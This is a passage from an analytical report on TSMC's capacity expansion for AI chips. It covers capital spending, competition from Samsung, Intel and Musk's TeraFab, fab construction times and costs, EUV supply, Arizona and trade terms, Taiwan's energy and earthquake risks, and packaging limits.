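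But the commitments protect TSMC less than their size suggests, because much of the money is for memory and other parts. Some agreements also let Nvidia cancel, reschedule or adjust its requirements before it places a firm order, according to its annual reports. A bigger problem is how long the commitments last. TSMC decides on a fab two to three years before it opens and then spreads the cost of the machines over about five years, so it needs orders to continue until seven or eight years after the decision. If Nvidia has promised to buy for only two or three of those years, TSMC carries the risk for the rest.

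TSMC can reduce that risk by keeping its plans flexible. In July it announced a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing its total there to $265 billion, but Wei declined to give a schedule and said it would depend on the market. TSMC can also move machines from one node to another, as it is doing with its 5-nanometre lines, which could let it use a fab for other customers if Nvidia no longer needs it.

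### The capital budget

TSMC's capital budget is the best public sign of how much demand it expects, because the company has to spend the money before it knows whether customers will order. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it set its 2026 budget at $52 billion to $56 billion, and in April the finance chief, Wendell Huang, expected spending at the high end of that range, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In July it raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

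TSMC kept that range in October while raising its sales forecast again (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). The unchanged budget is weak evidence of doubt, since TSMC could hardly have ordered and installed many more machines before the end of December. It may have trouble spending even what it has budgeted. It spent $29.5 billion in the second and third quarters together. If it spent about as much in the first quarter as the $11.5 billion it spent in the quarter before, it would have to spend about $19 billion in the fourth quarter just to reach the bottom of the range.

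| Year, and date of forecast | Capital expenditure | Growth in revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $29.8 billion | | 33% |
| 2025, actual | $40.9 billion | 36% | 33% |
| 2026, forecast in January | $52–56 billion | close to 30% | 33–35% |
| 2026, forecast in July | $60–64 billion | slightly above 40% | 35–37% |
| 2026, forecast in October | $60–64 billion | about 44% | 34–36% |

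TSMC's capital budget has doubled in two years, but the share of revenue it invests has barely changed. That share is lower than in 2021 and 2022, when TSMC spent about half of its revenue on new capacity. Rising wafer prices explain part of the drop, but the spending also strains TSMC's finances less than it did then. In 2025 TSMC generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash from its operations and spent NT$1.3 trillion of it on buildings and equipment. At the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities.

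Doubling the budget would not double capacity. When an analyst asked in July why the budget had grown, Wei said the main reason was demand and the second was inflation, since TSMC now pays more for the same tools. New nodes are also more expensive to equip. Wendell Huang said in January that capacity for a thousand 2-nanometre wafers a month costs substantially more than the same capacity at 3 nanometres, and that A14 will cost even more. Between 70 and 80 percent of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes, and the rest is for older technologies, packaging, testing and making the masks that carry circuit patterns.

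TSMC has given no figure for its capital spending in 2027. Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. The survey average is about 20 percent above the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 range, and UBS's forecast is 45 percent above it. The technology commentator 吳金榮 told the Taiwanese magazine Business Next that he expected about $80 billion, because TSMC was adding four 3-nanometre fabs around the world and expanding 2-nanometre production.

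In January Bruce Lu suggested that TSMC might spend $200 billion over the next three years, about twice as much as in the previous three. Wendell Huang said only that spending would be "significantly higher" than before. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026 and $75 billion in 2027, it could cut its budget to $65 billion in 2028 and still pass $200 billion. Analysts may be wrong about 2027, but their estimates suggest that few expect TSMC to stop expanding soon.

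### The charge that TSMC builds too little

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that TSMC's caution was holding back the AI industry. He said TSMC loses little when it builds too few fabs because its customers have to wait. Nvidia and the cloud companies lose far more, but their lost sales don't appear in anyone's accounts. Thompson thought begging TSMC for more wafers was useless because it amounted to asking TSMC to take on their risk. He argued that they should instead help Intel or Samsung become a real alternative, because TSMC would build more if it were afraid of losing customers.

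The newsvendor table supports the first part of this argument. TSMC's target falls from 71 to 55 percent when half of the unmet orders come back, and customers come back because they have nowhere else to go. A good competitor would raise the target again, possibly above 71 percent, because a customer that moves to another foundry may stay there for several generations of chips.

Analysts have raised milder versions of this with Wei. In July Hariharan suggested that a market leader should not want its customers to be short of supply for a very long time. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts generally assumed that demand for the newest nodes exceeded supply by 30 to 50 percent, and asked whether the true gap was larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

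TSMC's record also suggests a bias towards caution. It raised its growth forecast for 2026 from close to 30 percent to about 44 percent within nine months, and Wei told analysts in January that "we used to be conservative". It has been short of capacity for AI since 2024. If it aimed for a 71 percent chance of meeting demand each year, and the years were independent, it would fall short three years in a row only about 2 percent of the time. But the years are not independent, because fabs take so long to build that the single decision to spend less in 2023 could explain most of the shortage that followed.

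TSMC's main reply is that it is already building as fast as it can. In October Wei called the expansion unprecedented and said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, according to the Wallstreetcn transcript. Until the new fabs open, TSMC is trying to get more wafers from its existing ones. It has also said that it will keep its fabs well used "through the cycle" and that it can earn a long-term gross margin of at least 56 percent. The promise to keep fabs well used is fair to shareholders, who would pay for idle ones, but it also confirms that TSMC does not plan to hold much spare capacity for its customers.

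Part of the shortage comes from TSMC's prices. Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, as he implied some memory makers had done, because its customers could not survive it. At a much higher price, customers would order fewer wafers and the shortage would shrink even if TSMC built no new fabs, so the size of the shortage doesn't show how many more fabs are needed. Keeping prices low may be good long-term business, because customers who feel well treated have less reason to look elsewhere, but it leaves TSMC to decide who gets the scarce wafers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert this bargaining power more openly in October than before.

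The criticism is most convincing for 2023 and 2024, when TSMC invested less while Nvidia's sales were multiplying. It is weaker now that the budget has doubled. TSMC also could not have known in 2023 how long the boom would last. If demand dips before the end of the decade, investors who now want more fabs may blame TSMC for building too many.

### Samsung, Intel and TeraFab

A customer that wants to leave TSMC has few alternatives. Wei said in July that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can go to another store. The customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, adapt its design and wait while production grows. By the timelines Wei gave in January, a company that started with another foundry in 2026 would get chips in volume between 2029 and 2031.

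Those delays protect TSMC, but they could also hide a loss of customers. If Nvidia or Apple decided during the current shortage to prepare a second supplier, TSMC's sales might not fall for several years. By then, TSMC would have built fabs for orders that were going to that supplier.

High memory prices have made Samsung extremely profitable, so it has money to spend. It also has a large customer outside the phone business in Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025 for chips from Samsung's new fab in Texas. But Samsung can't fix its yields simply by spending more, and Nvidia has already left it once.

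Intel has political support from the US government, which became a major shareholder in 2025. A few weeks later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel but didn't promise to use its fabs. Asked in January whether TSMC should worry, Wei called Intel a "formidable" competitor but said that money didn't decide the contest. Intel's 18A process is now in volume production, and its next one, 14A, will compete directly with TSMC's A14. According to 吳金榮 in Business Next, Intel's finance chief has said that 14A's defects are falling faster than on any Intel process since the 22-nanometre one. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many good chips an outside customer would get.

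Both companies need lithography machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML, which also supplies TSMC and can't keep up with orders. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked in July whether rivals might reserve so many machines that TSMC would run short. TSMC said it orders well in advance and expected no bottleneck. The risk still gives TSMC another reason to commit early, because a machine that goes to Intel adds to a rival's capacity and delays TSMC's own.

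Elon Musk has instead chosen to start a new chipmaking project, TeraFab in Texas, which would make AI chips for his own companies. Musk complained in 2025 that his suppliers would not make enough chips even in the best case, so the project responds directly to the kind of under-building that Thompson criticised. It would also face every difficulty on Wei's list, with no process of its own, no experienced workforce and no record with customers.

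In October Wei said TSMC was considering working with TeraFab (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026)). He told analysts that the two were discussing whether TSMC could use the project's capacity, and that several arrangements were possible as long as TSMC ran the fab. 王志仁, editor-in-chief of Business Next, thought TSMC would most likely rent land from TeraFab and put up its own building there, and that it would not agree to manage a fab Musk had built.

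The talks suggest that Musk finds it hard to do without TSMC, and that TSMC would rather join a possible competitor than lose orders to it. They fit Thompson's prediction that the threat of competition would make TSMC build more, although American political pressure to invest in the country is another likely reason. Any wafers TSMC made on Musk's site would count towards the doubling Huang forecast, but wafers customers bought from Samsung or Intel would not. A rival's success in the 2030s could therefore leave TSMC short of Huang's figure even if demand for AI chips grew as much as he expected.

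## How new fabs are built, and where

TSMC took about two years and eight months to bring its first fab in Japan from groundbreaking to volume production, and about three and a half years for its first in Arizona. Rivals are no faster, so most of the leading-edge capacity available before 2030 will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. TSMC is now building at four to five times its usual pace, and would have to keep up roughly that pace to double its capacity by 2035.

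### From empty land to full output

In Taiwan the government prepares land in science parks, brings in power and water, and leases plots to chipmakers. TSMC can start building soon after it decides to, although expanding a park may require a long environmental review. In Arizona the company had to buy land and satisfy city, county, state and federal authorities. Wei said in January 2025 that TSMC had helped draw up some 18,000 rules there, at a cost of $35 million, because local officials had none for such a plant. A year later TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth fab and first packaging plant in Arizona, according to LSEG's transcript of the January 2026 call.

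A fab needs very heavy foundations because slight vibrations can blur the patterns that the machines print. In the clean room, fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through holes in the floor, carrying dust away from the wafers. The floors below hold pumps, pipes and tanks for gases, chemicals and purified water. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, has estimated that construction takes an average of 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States.

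Contractors then install hundreds of machines and connect each one to its supplies. The largest are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers. Each arrives in about 40 freight containers and takes months to reassemble.

The next step is qualification. Engineers run test wafers through the line and adjust the machines until the results match those of an existing fab, and customers test the chips before accepting them. Qualification is slow because a wafer spends several months in the fab, and a fault found at the end may have come from any of hundreds of earlier steps.

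During the ramp, TSMC adds machines and raises the yield until the fab reaches full volume. Its 2-nanometre node (N2) entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. N2 brought in 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, according to the Wallstreetcn transcript of the October call. Even this fast ramp took three quarters to make much difference to sales.

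| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | a few months in a Taiwanese science park, a year or more elsewhere |
| Building and clean room | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States |
| Installing and qualifying machines | 12 to 18 months |
| Ramp to full volume | one to two years |

Some of these steps overlap, since TSMC can install machines in one part of a building while contractors finish another. The second Arizona fab is a check on the third row. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half later.

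In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028 (Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026)). That leaves 15 to 20 months for the whole project, about as long as Exyte allows for the building alone. TSMC has probably prepared the site already, or will use a building it had planned for another node.

A fab for a new node also has to wait for the technology. Wei said in July that developing a node such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". By then, A14 test chips had reached close to 90 percent of their target performance and close to 90 percent yield on a standard memory circuit. By October TSMC was already preparing A14 capacity, although it hasn't finished developing the process and won't begin trial production until 2027.

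If later nodes take as long, TSMC will have to start work on them between 2028 and 2030 for them to reach full volume by 2035. It could start an ordinary fab as late as 2031 or 2032 and still have it count towards Huang's forecast.

### Why each node costs more

The cost of capacity is usually stated as the money needed to add capacity for 1,000 wafers a month. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said this cost rises from one node to the next because the machines are more expensive and the processes more complex.

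Complexity raises the cost because a wafer goes through the same types of machine many times. For each type,

machines needed = wafers per month × passes per wafer ÷ passes one machine can do per month.

If a fab makes 25,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 20 passes through an EUV machine, and one machine can do 100,000 passes a month, the fab needs five machines. If the next node needs 25 passes per wafer, the fab needs 6.25 machines, or 25 percent more, to make the same number of wafers. If the price of each machine also rises by 12 percent, TSMC's spending on EUV machines goes up by 40 percent.

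The N2 node adds steps because its transistors have a new shape. In a 3-nanometre (N3) transistor, the gate that switches the current covers three sides of a thin fin of silicon. In an N2 transistor, it surrounds several stacked silicon sheets. The fab makes these sheets by depositing alternating layers of two materials and etching one of them away, which takes extra deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection.

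TSMC has never published the cost in dollars. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated in 2023 that a fab for 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $20 billion at 3 nanometres and $28 billion at 2 nanometres. TSMC has announced the cost and size of individual fabs, which allows some comparisons.

| Fab | Total cost | Wafers a month | Cost per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
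| Kumamoto, first fab (28 to 12 nm) | $8.6 billion | 55,000 | $156 million |
| Arizona, original plan of 2020 (5 nm) | $12 billion | 20,000 | $600 million |
| IBS estimate for 3 nm | $20 billion | 50,000 | $400 million |
| IBS estimate for 2 nm | $28 billion | 50,000 | $560 million |
| A14, if the cost rises by 40 percent again | $39 billion | 50,000 | $784 million |

The last row is only an illustration, since no reliable estimate for A14 exists. The Arizona plan cost more per wafer than either IBS estimate, even though it was for an older node. The planned fab was small and in an expensive place, and TSMC later changed both its size and its node.

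TSMC's own spending provides a rough check on the IBS estimates. From 2016 to 2025, it spent about $230 billion and added about 8 million wafers of yearly capacity. That is about $350 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, across all nodes and including packaging. Some of the money went to fabs that haven't opened yet, so the IBS estimates look reasonable.

### What the budget buys

The midpoint of TSMC's budget range for 2026 is $62 billion, and about three-quarters of that, or $46.5 billion, is for advanced processes. At IBS's cost for 2 nanometres, this would pay for capacity of 83,000 wafers a month, or about a million a year. That would increase TSMC's capacity by 6 percent, slightly less than the 7.2 percent a year needed to double it in a decade. The same money would add 8 percent at the 3-nanometre cost and 4 percent at the illustrative A14 cost.

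Inflation reduces these amounts further, although Wei gave no rate in July. If machine prices had risen 5 percent since January, about $2.7 billion of the $8 billion that TSMC added to its budget in July would only cover the higher price of machines it had already planned to buy. The IBS estimates are also three years old, so a 2-nanometre fab probably costs more than $28 billion now.

Doubling TSMC's capacity means adding 1.4 million wafers a month, which would cost about $790 billion if all the new capacity cost as much as 2-nanometre capacity. If advanced processes kept their three-quarters share of the budget, TSMC would have to spend about $1.06 trillion over ten years. A budget that started at $62 billion and grew 11 or 12 percent a year would cover that. If the cost of capacity rose 5 percent a year, the total would be $1.33 trillion, and the budget would have to grow about 16 percent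 a year.

Either rate is well below the growth of the past two years, when the budget doubled. Morningstar raised its forecasts of TSMC's spending from 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22 percent after the July call. Its analysts thought TSMC was responding to higher 2027 budgets at the cloud companies. So TSMC can probably afford to double its capacity if its revenue keeps growing. The calculation overstates the cost in one respect, because some of the new wafers will be on older nodes that cost far less.

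### Getting more from existing fabs

TSMC can't wait three years for all of its new capacity, so it is also changing what its existing fabs make. The quickest way to do this is to convert 5-nanometre (N5) lines to N3. The two nodes share most of their machines and the same basic type of transistor, so TSMC can reuse the building and add only the machines that N3 needs more of.

Recent sales are consistent with TSMC converting a lot of N5 capacity to N3. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N5 fell from 33 to 28 percent of wafer revenue while N3 rose from 30 to 33 percent. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, N3 sales rose by 28 percent in the quarter and N5 sales fell by about 1 percent. Price changes and better yields could explain some of the difference.

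Converting a line from N5 to N3 can reduce its output, because N3 wafers need more passes through the machines. A line that made 10,000 N5 wafers a month might make only 8,000 N3 wafers unless TSMC added equipment. TSMC also loses the N5 wafers, which some customers still want, including Nvidia for its Blackwell chips.

TSMC also shares capacity among its 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines. Only some layers of a 3-nanometre chip need the newest machines. If a 3-nanometre line is short of equipment for a simpler step, an older line with idle machines can do that step. Customers get more of the scarce chips, but total wafer output rises only by what the idle machines add.

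TSMC can also get more wafers from each machine by shortening repairs, reducing waiting time between steps or speeding up the recipe. Making 3 percent more wafers with the same equipment would add about 510,000 a year. That is nearly as many as TSMC expected in 2022 from its first two Arizona fabs combined, which was slightly over 600,000 a year. Gains of 3 percent a year for ten years would raise capacity by 34 percent, about a third of the way to doubling. TSMC hasn't published its actual rate of improvement, and each new node adds steps that reduce how many wafers the same equipment can make.

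### EUV machines and other equipment

Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It supplies Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC, and the makers of memory chips need them too. The machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each costs more than €200 million, and ASML recorded sales of 48 in 2025.

On the assumptions above, TSMC would need about 280 EUV machines to double its capacity if every new wafer were leading-edge. That is 28 a year for ten years, more than half of what ASML sold in 2025. According to a Morgan Stanley analyst on TSMC's July call, ASML had announced more EUV capacity for 2028 the day before. EUV supply therefore doesn't rule out Huang's forecast, but it could limit how much TSMC adds in any one year before 2028.

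TSMC sounded less confident about equipment supply in October than in July. On the July call it expected no bottlenecks, according to LSEG. Cliff Hou, a senior vice-president, later told a trade fair in Taipei that suppliers were running behind because they lacked workers and tools, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), which draws on a Taiwanese report. On the October call, Wendell Huang then described equipment supply as tight.

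Hou also said that TSMC had nearly doubled its estimate of the equipment it would need for 2026. It made the first estimate at the end of 2025, raised it to 1.5 times the original figure early in 2026, and raised it again to 1.9 times by July. TSMC's budget rose by only 15 percent between January and July. The first estimate may already have been out of date when TSMC set its January budget, or TSMC may receive and pay for many of the machines in 2027 or later. The second explanation would fit analysts' forecasts of a much larger budget for 2027.

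Equipment suppliers now face the same forecasting problem as TSMC. AsiaAI.FYI warns that over-ordering by chipmakers could leave them with a glut.

ASML's next type of machine, called High-NA EUV, prints finer lines in a single exposure but covers only 429 mm², half the usual area. Nvidia's GPU dies are nearly twice that size, so a fab would have to stitch each layer together from two exposures. Wei said in October that TSMC would start using High-NA in 2030, when he expected it to be mature and cheap enough. The company plans larger masks for 2031, which could restore the full area. Until then, TSMC and Nvidia will depend on ordinary EUV machines.

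### The building programme

Reports of the October call differ on how many fabs TSMC is building. NOWnews, a Taiwanese site, put the number at nearly 20, while 三立新聞網 reported nearly 25 in *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度*. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn gave both numbers on the same page, with "nearly 25 projects" in its summary and "nearly 20" factories in its transcript.

The figure of nearly 20 plants is almost certainly right. In the Wallstreetcn transcript, Wei lists 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants abroad, for a total of 18 or 19. Hou had given the same breakdown in September. The larger number may come from a mistake in live translation, or from another plan. In July, *미국엔 148조, 안방엔 공장 25개…초격차 굳히는 TSMC의 질주* (도, 2026) reported that TSMC would build 25 more factories in Taiwan over five years.

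The "nearly 20" fabs may include some that TSMC has not started, since Wei said it would build the 13 Taiwanese plants "over the next several years". The count also combines wafer fabs with packaging plants. In its building plans, TSMC often counts each stage of a large site as a fab, while the nine 12-inch fabs in its company profile are whole sites, so adding 20 fabs to those nine would not triple its capacity.

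The main fabs with published plans, as of the October call, were these:

| Place | Fab | Node | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | several | N2 | since late 2025, with more to come |
| Tainan | new fab | N3 | first half of 2027 |
| Tainan | further fab, announced in October | N3 | first half of 2028 |
| Arizona | first | 4 nm | since late 2024 |
| Arizona | second | N3 | third quarter of 2027 |
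| Arizona | third | N2 and newer | under construction |
| Kumamoto | first | 28 to 12 nm | since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto | second | N3 | 2028 |
| Dresden | first | 28 to 12 nm | under construction |

TSMC brought some of these dates forward during the year. In April it expected the second Arizona fab to start production in the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan), and by October it had narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly ahead of its plan. Plans changed more for the second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which was already under construction in January although TSMC had not decided which node it would run. TSMC then chose N3, so the fab could now make AI processors rather than the older types of chip it might have made.

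In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu interpreted the additional Tainan fab as a sign that TSMC expects strong AI demand to last for years. That seems fair, because N3 entered production in 2022, and a fab that opens in 2028 needs N3 customers well into the 2030s.

The programme gives some idea of whether TSMC is building fast enough for Huang's forecast. If 15 of the plants are wafer fabs and each makes 300,000 wafers a year, as TSMC expected of its first Arizona fabs, they would add 4.5 million wafers a year in total, about a quarter of the 17 million that a doubling requires. Finishing them in three years would add 1.5 million wafers of annual capacity each year, close to the average of 1.7 million that TSMC needs, but finishing them in five would add only 0.9 million.

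Taiwanese fabs may well be larger than Arizona's, and higher output from existing machines would also help. But on these numbers, TSMC would need to keep building at about its current rate for the whole decade. Its normal rate would be far too slow, since Hou said that nearly 20 fabs at once was four to five times what TSMC used to build.

### Arizona and the cost of building abroad

TSMC says it builds abroad because customers want some of their chips made outside Taiwan and governments provide support. Its planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. Before July, TSMC planned six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre there. Wei said the latest $100 billion would probably pay for at least four more plants, counting both wafer fabs and packaging plants.

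If it pays for exactly four fabs, each will cost $25 billion, far more than the $14 billion that IBS's figure implies for a 2-nanometre fab making 25,000 wafers a month. The new fabs may be larger than the first ones, or TSMC may build more than four. Some of the difference probably comes from the higher cost of building in America, where construction takes longer and skilled workers are scarce. TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab in 2023 because it couldn't find enough people to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

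Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States vary widely. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, used to put it at 50 percent. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10 percent more than in Taiwan, because most of the cost is machinery that costs the same everywhere. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said that year that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more.

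Based on TSMC's accounts, the cost gap between its new overseas fabs and its other fabs appears large while the overseas ones are new. In October, TSMC expected the new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026. If those fabs bring in a tenth of its revenue and its overall margin is 66 percent, their margin would be about 48 percent, compared with 68 percent for the other fabs. For each dollar of sales, the new overseas fabs would have costs of 52 cents and the others 32 cents. The overseas figure includes the fab in Japan, which makes older types of chips that sell for less.

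The two kinds of estimate are compatible. A new fab makes few wafers at first, and the full cost of its machines is spread over them, so each wafer is very expensive. The cost per wafer falls as output rises. Hutcheson compared the cost of the process itself. TSMC still expects the effect on its margin to grow to three or four percentage points over the next few years, because more American fabs will be at the expensive early stage.

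Governments pay part of the cost. Germany promised €5 billion towards the Dresden fab, half its cost, and Japan has subsidised both fabs in Kumamoto. The United States granted TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona, but its tax credit is worth far more. A law passed in 2025 raised the credit to 35 percent of what a chipmaker spends on a qualifying fab, so a $20 billion fab could earn a $7 billion credit. As passed, the law covers only projects whose construction starts by the end of 2026, which gave TSMC a good reason to start building more Arizona fabs that year.

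Arizona may not remain TSMC's only American site. Wei confirmed in October that the company was considering Texas and had sent a team there, and Focus Taiwan linked this to the talks about Elon Musk's TeraFab. A second state would give TSMC another source of power, water and workers, but the company would have to start again with new officials and contractors after spending five years learning how to build in Phoenix.

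### Trade terms and the 40 percent figure

American trade policy also pushes TSMC to build in the United States. On 15 January 2026, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent and to exempt some chips from any separate chip tariff.

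The size of the tariff exemption depends on how much a company builds. While a Taiwanese chipmaker is building a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times that fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the fab is complete, the allowance drops to 1.5 times, although the company also has more American output by then. For a fab of 25,000 wafers a month, the allowance covers chips from 62,500 wafers a month during construction and 37,500 afterwards.

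This matters only if the chip tariff is high. In late 2026, President Trump spoke of a 200 percent tariff and said TSMC would build in Texas, according to Taiwanese television news. At that rate, chips made in Arizona would be cheaper for American buyers than imports outside the allowance, even if they cost 50 percent more to make.

After the deal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February that this was impossible, because the industry had developed in Taiwan over decades and would keep expanding there.

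Cheng is right if the figure refers to all of Taiwan's production. Forty percent of TSMC's capacity alone is 6.8 million wafers a year, which would take about 23 fabs making 300,000 wafers a year each. Even if all the plants that Wei added in July were wafer fabs, Arizona would have about ten. They would make 3 million wafers a year, or 18 percent of TSMC's current capacity. That share would shrink once the Taiwanese fabs open.

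The figure is less far-fetched if it covers only the newest nodes. In 2025 Wei said that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once the original plan was complete, and TSMC has since added more fabs there. According to a translated summary of the January call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a significant share of 2-nanometre capacity will go to the United States, though Taiwan will remain the main base. But TSMC is also adding 2-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, and it has no schedule for its latest $100 billion investment in Arizona.

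The location of a TSMC fab makes no difference to the total capacity in Huang's forecast, but it could affect how quickly TSMC adds that capacity. If Exyte's averages hold, customers would wait about a year and a half longer for wafers from a new fab in Arizona than from one in Taiwan.

### Taiwan's risks and limits

Around 70 percent of the plants in the programme are in Taiwan, so the island will still make most of the world's AI chips in the early 2030s. China claims Taiwan and has repeatedly held military exercises around it. A blockade could stop chip exports without damaging any fabs. Taiwan imports more than 90 percent of its energy and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates almost half of its electricity.

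Earthquakes are a more frequent danger. One in southern Taiwan in January 2025 ruined wafers in production and cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion. That is a small sum for the company, but the fabs in Tainan are close together, and a stronger earthquake could interrupt much of the world's 3-nanometre production. The fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto provide some insurance, although Kumamoto also has serious earthquakes.

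Electricity may be the tightest limit on building fabs in Taiwan. When an analyst asked in January whether power would hold back AI, TSMC's management said its first concern was Taiwan's supply, according to StatementDog. The company used about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or roughly 2,000 for each wafer it shipped. S&P Global estimated in 2024 that TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity would rise from 8 percent in 2023 to 24 percent in 2030.

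Leading-edge wafers take far more electricity to make than the average wafer because they go through more steps, and because an EUV machine uses about a megawatt. If each wafer takes 4,000 kilowatt-hours, a fab that makes 300,000 a year needs a steady 137 megawatts or so. Ten such fabs would need 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor provides. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and its offshore wind farms and gas terminals have been delayed. TSMC can build a fab in three years, but a new power station with its grid connections often takes longer.

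During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the worst in more than half a century, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland to save water for homes and factories, and TSMC hired tanker trucks as a precaution. Fabs clean wafers with very pure water after many steps. TSMC now recycles most of it and buys treated waste water from plants in Tainan, so new fabs need less fresh water than the number of wafers would suggest. A dry year could still force the government to choose between supplying fabs and irrigating farms.

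Taiwan is also short of workers to build and equip fabs. Its population is shrinking, and the same contractors, electricians and equipment engineers have to serve 13 sites. AsiaAI.FYI argues that these shortages, together with limited land, would push TSMC abroad even without American pressure. The argument has some merit, but the United States is short of the same workers, and TSMC would hardly have chosen such an expensive place first if it had only wanted room to grow.

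Running the fabs also takes experienced managers. Y.J. Mii, one of TSMC's two chief operating officers, spoke at a forum in September about a gap in talent management as the company expands overseas (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). TSMC has usually staffed a new fab with engineers from an older one nearby, who already know the process and can go back to ask a colleague. That works between neighbouring buildings in Tainan, but it is much harder when the new fabs are in Phoenix, Kumamoto and Dresden and TSMC is also trying to make more wafers than ever at its older fabs in Taiwan.

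## Packaging, memory and data centre power

In January 2026, the cloud companies told C.C. Wei that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck in AI. By July, Wei was telling analysts that a packaging shortage limited his customers' growth, and Huang had twice complained about memory supply. TSMC could therefore make many more wafers without adding any working AI systems, because every system also needs packages, memory and a site with enough electricity.

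### The scarcest input

If a system needs *w* wafers, *p* packages, *m* units of memory and *s* megawatts of power, and a year's supplies of these are *W*, *P*, *M* and *S*, then

systems = min(*W*/*w*, *P*/*p*, *M*/*m*, *S*/*s*).

Each fraction is the number of systems that one input would allow if nothing else ran out, and the smallest fraction sets the output.

At the yield assumed earlier, the dies for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs need 3.2 wafers. Each GPU has eight stacks of memory, or 576 per rack. We also assume that the packages take eight CoWoS wafers and that the rack and its cooling draw a quarter of a megawatt. The yearly supplies in this table are invented.

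| Input | Supply in a year | Needed per rack | Racks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU wafers | 320,000 | 3.2 | 100,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 560,000 | 8 | 70,000 |
| Memory stacks | 46 million | 576 | 80,000 |
| Power at new sites | 22.5 gigawatts | 0.25 megawatts | 90,000 |

Packaging limits output to 70,000 racks. If TSMC doubled its output of GPU wafers, there would be enough dies for 200,000 racks, but Nvidia could still build only 70,000. Doubling the supply of CoWoS packaging instead would raise output by 14 percent, to 80,000, because memory would then run out.

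The formula is a little too strict. Nvidia can store unpackaged dies for later or sell some GPUs with less memory. It can also ship racks to customers who don't yet have the power to run them, so a power shortage could limit the number of working systems for some time before it reduced Nvidia's sales. But Nvidia won't keep ordering wafers it can't use, so a long shortage of any other input would eventually weaken TSMC's reason to build fabs.

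### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

A Blackwell GPU can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory. An ordinary circuit board can't fit enough wires between the chips to carry that much data, so TSMC mounts the chips on an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring. It makes many interposers at once on a 300 mm wafer, then attaches tested GPU dies and memory stacks through thousands of tiny solder bumps. After filling the gaps with resin, it cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each on a substrate that connects to the rest of the server.

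Larger interposers hold more dies and memory, but fewer fit on a wafer. Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and that he thought no other company could, according to the Wallstreetcn transcript. TSMC plans a 9.5-times version and is also developing one about fourteen times the limit. The following counts assume square interposers in a regular grid with no gaps, using the wafer up to its edge.

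| Interposer area | Side of the square | Number per 300 mm wafer | Number per 310 mm square panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 55 mm | 16 | 25 |
| 5.5 reticles | 69 mm | 9 | 16 |
| 9.5 reticles | 90 mm | 5 | 9 |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 2 | 4 |

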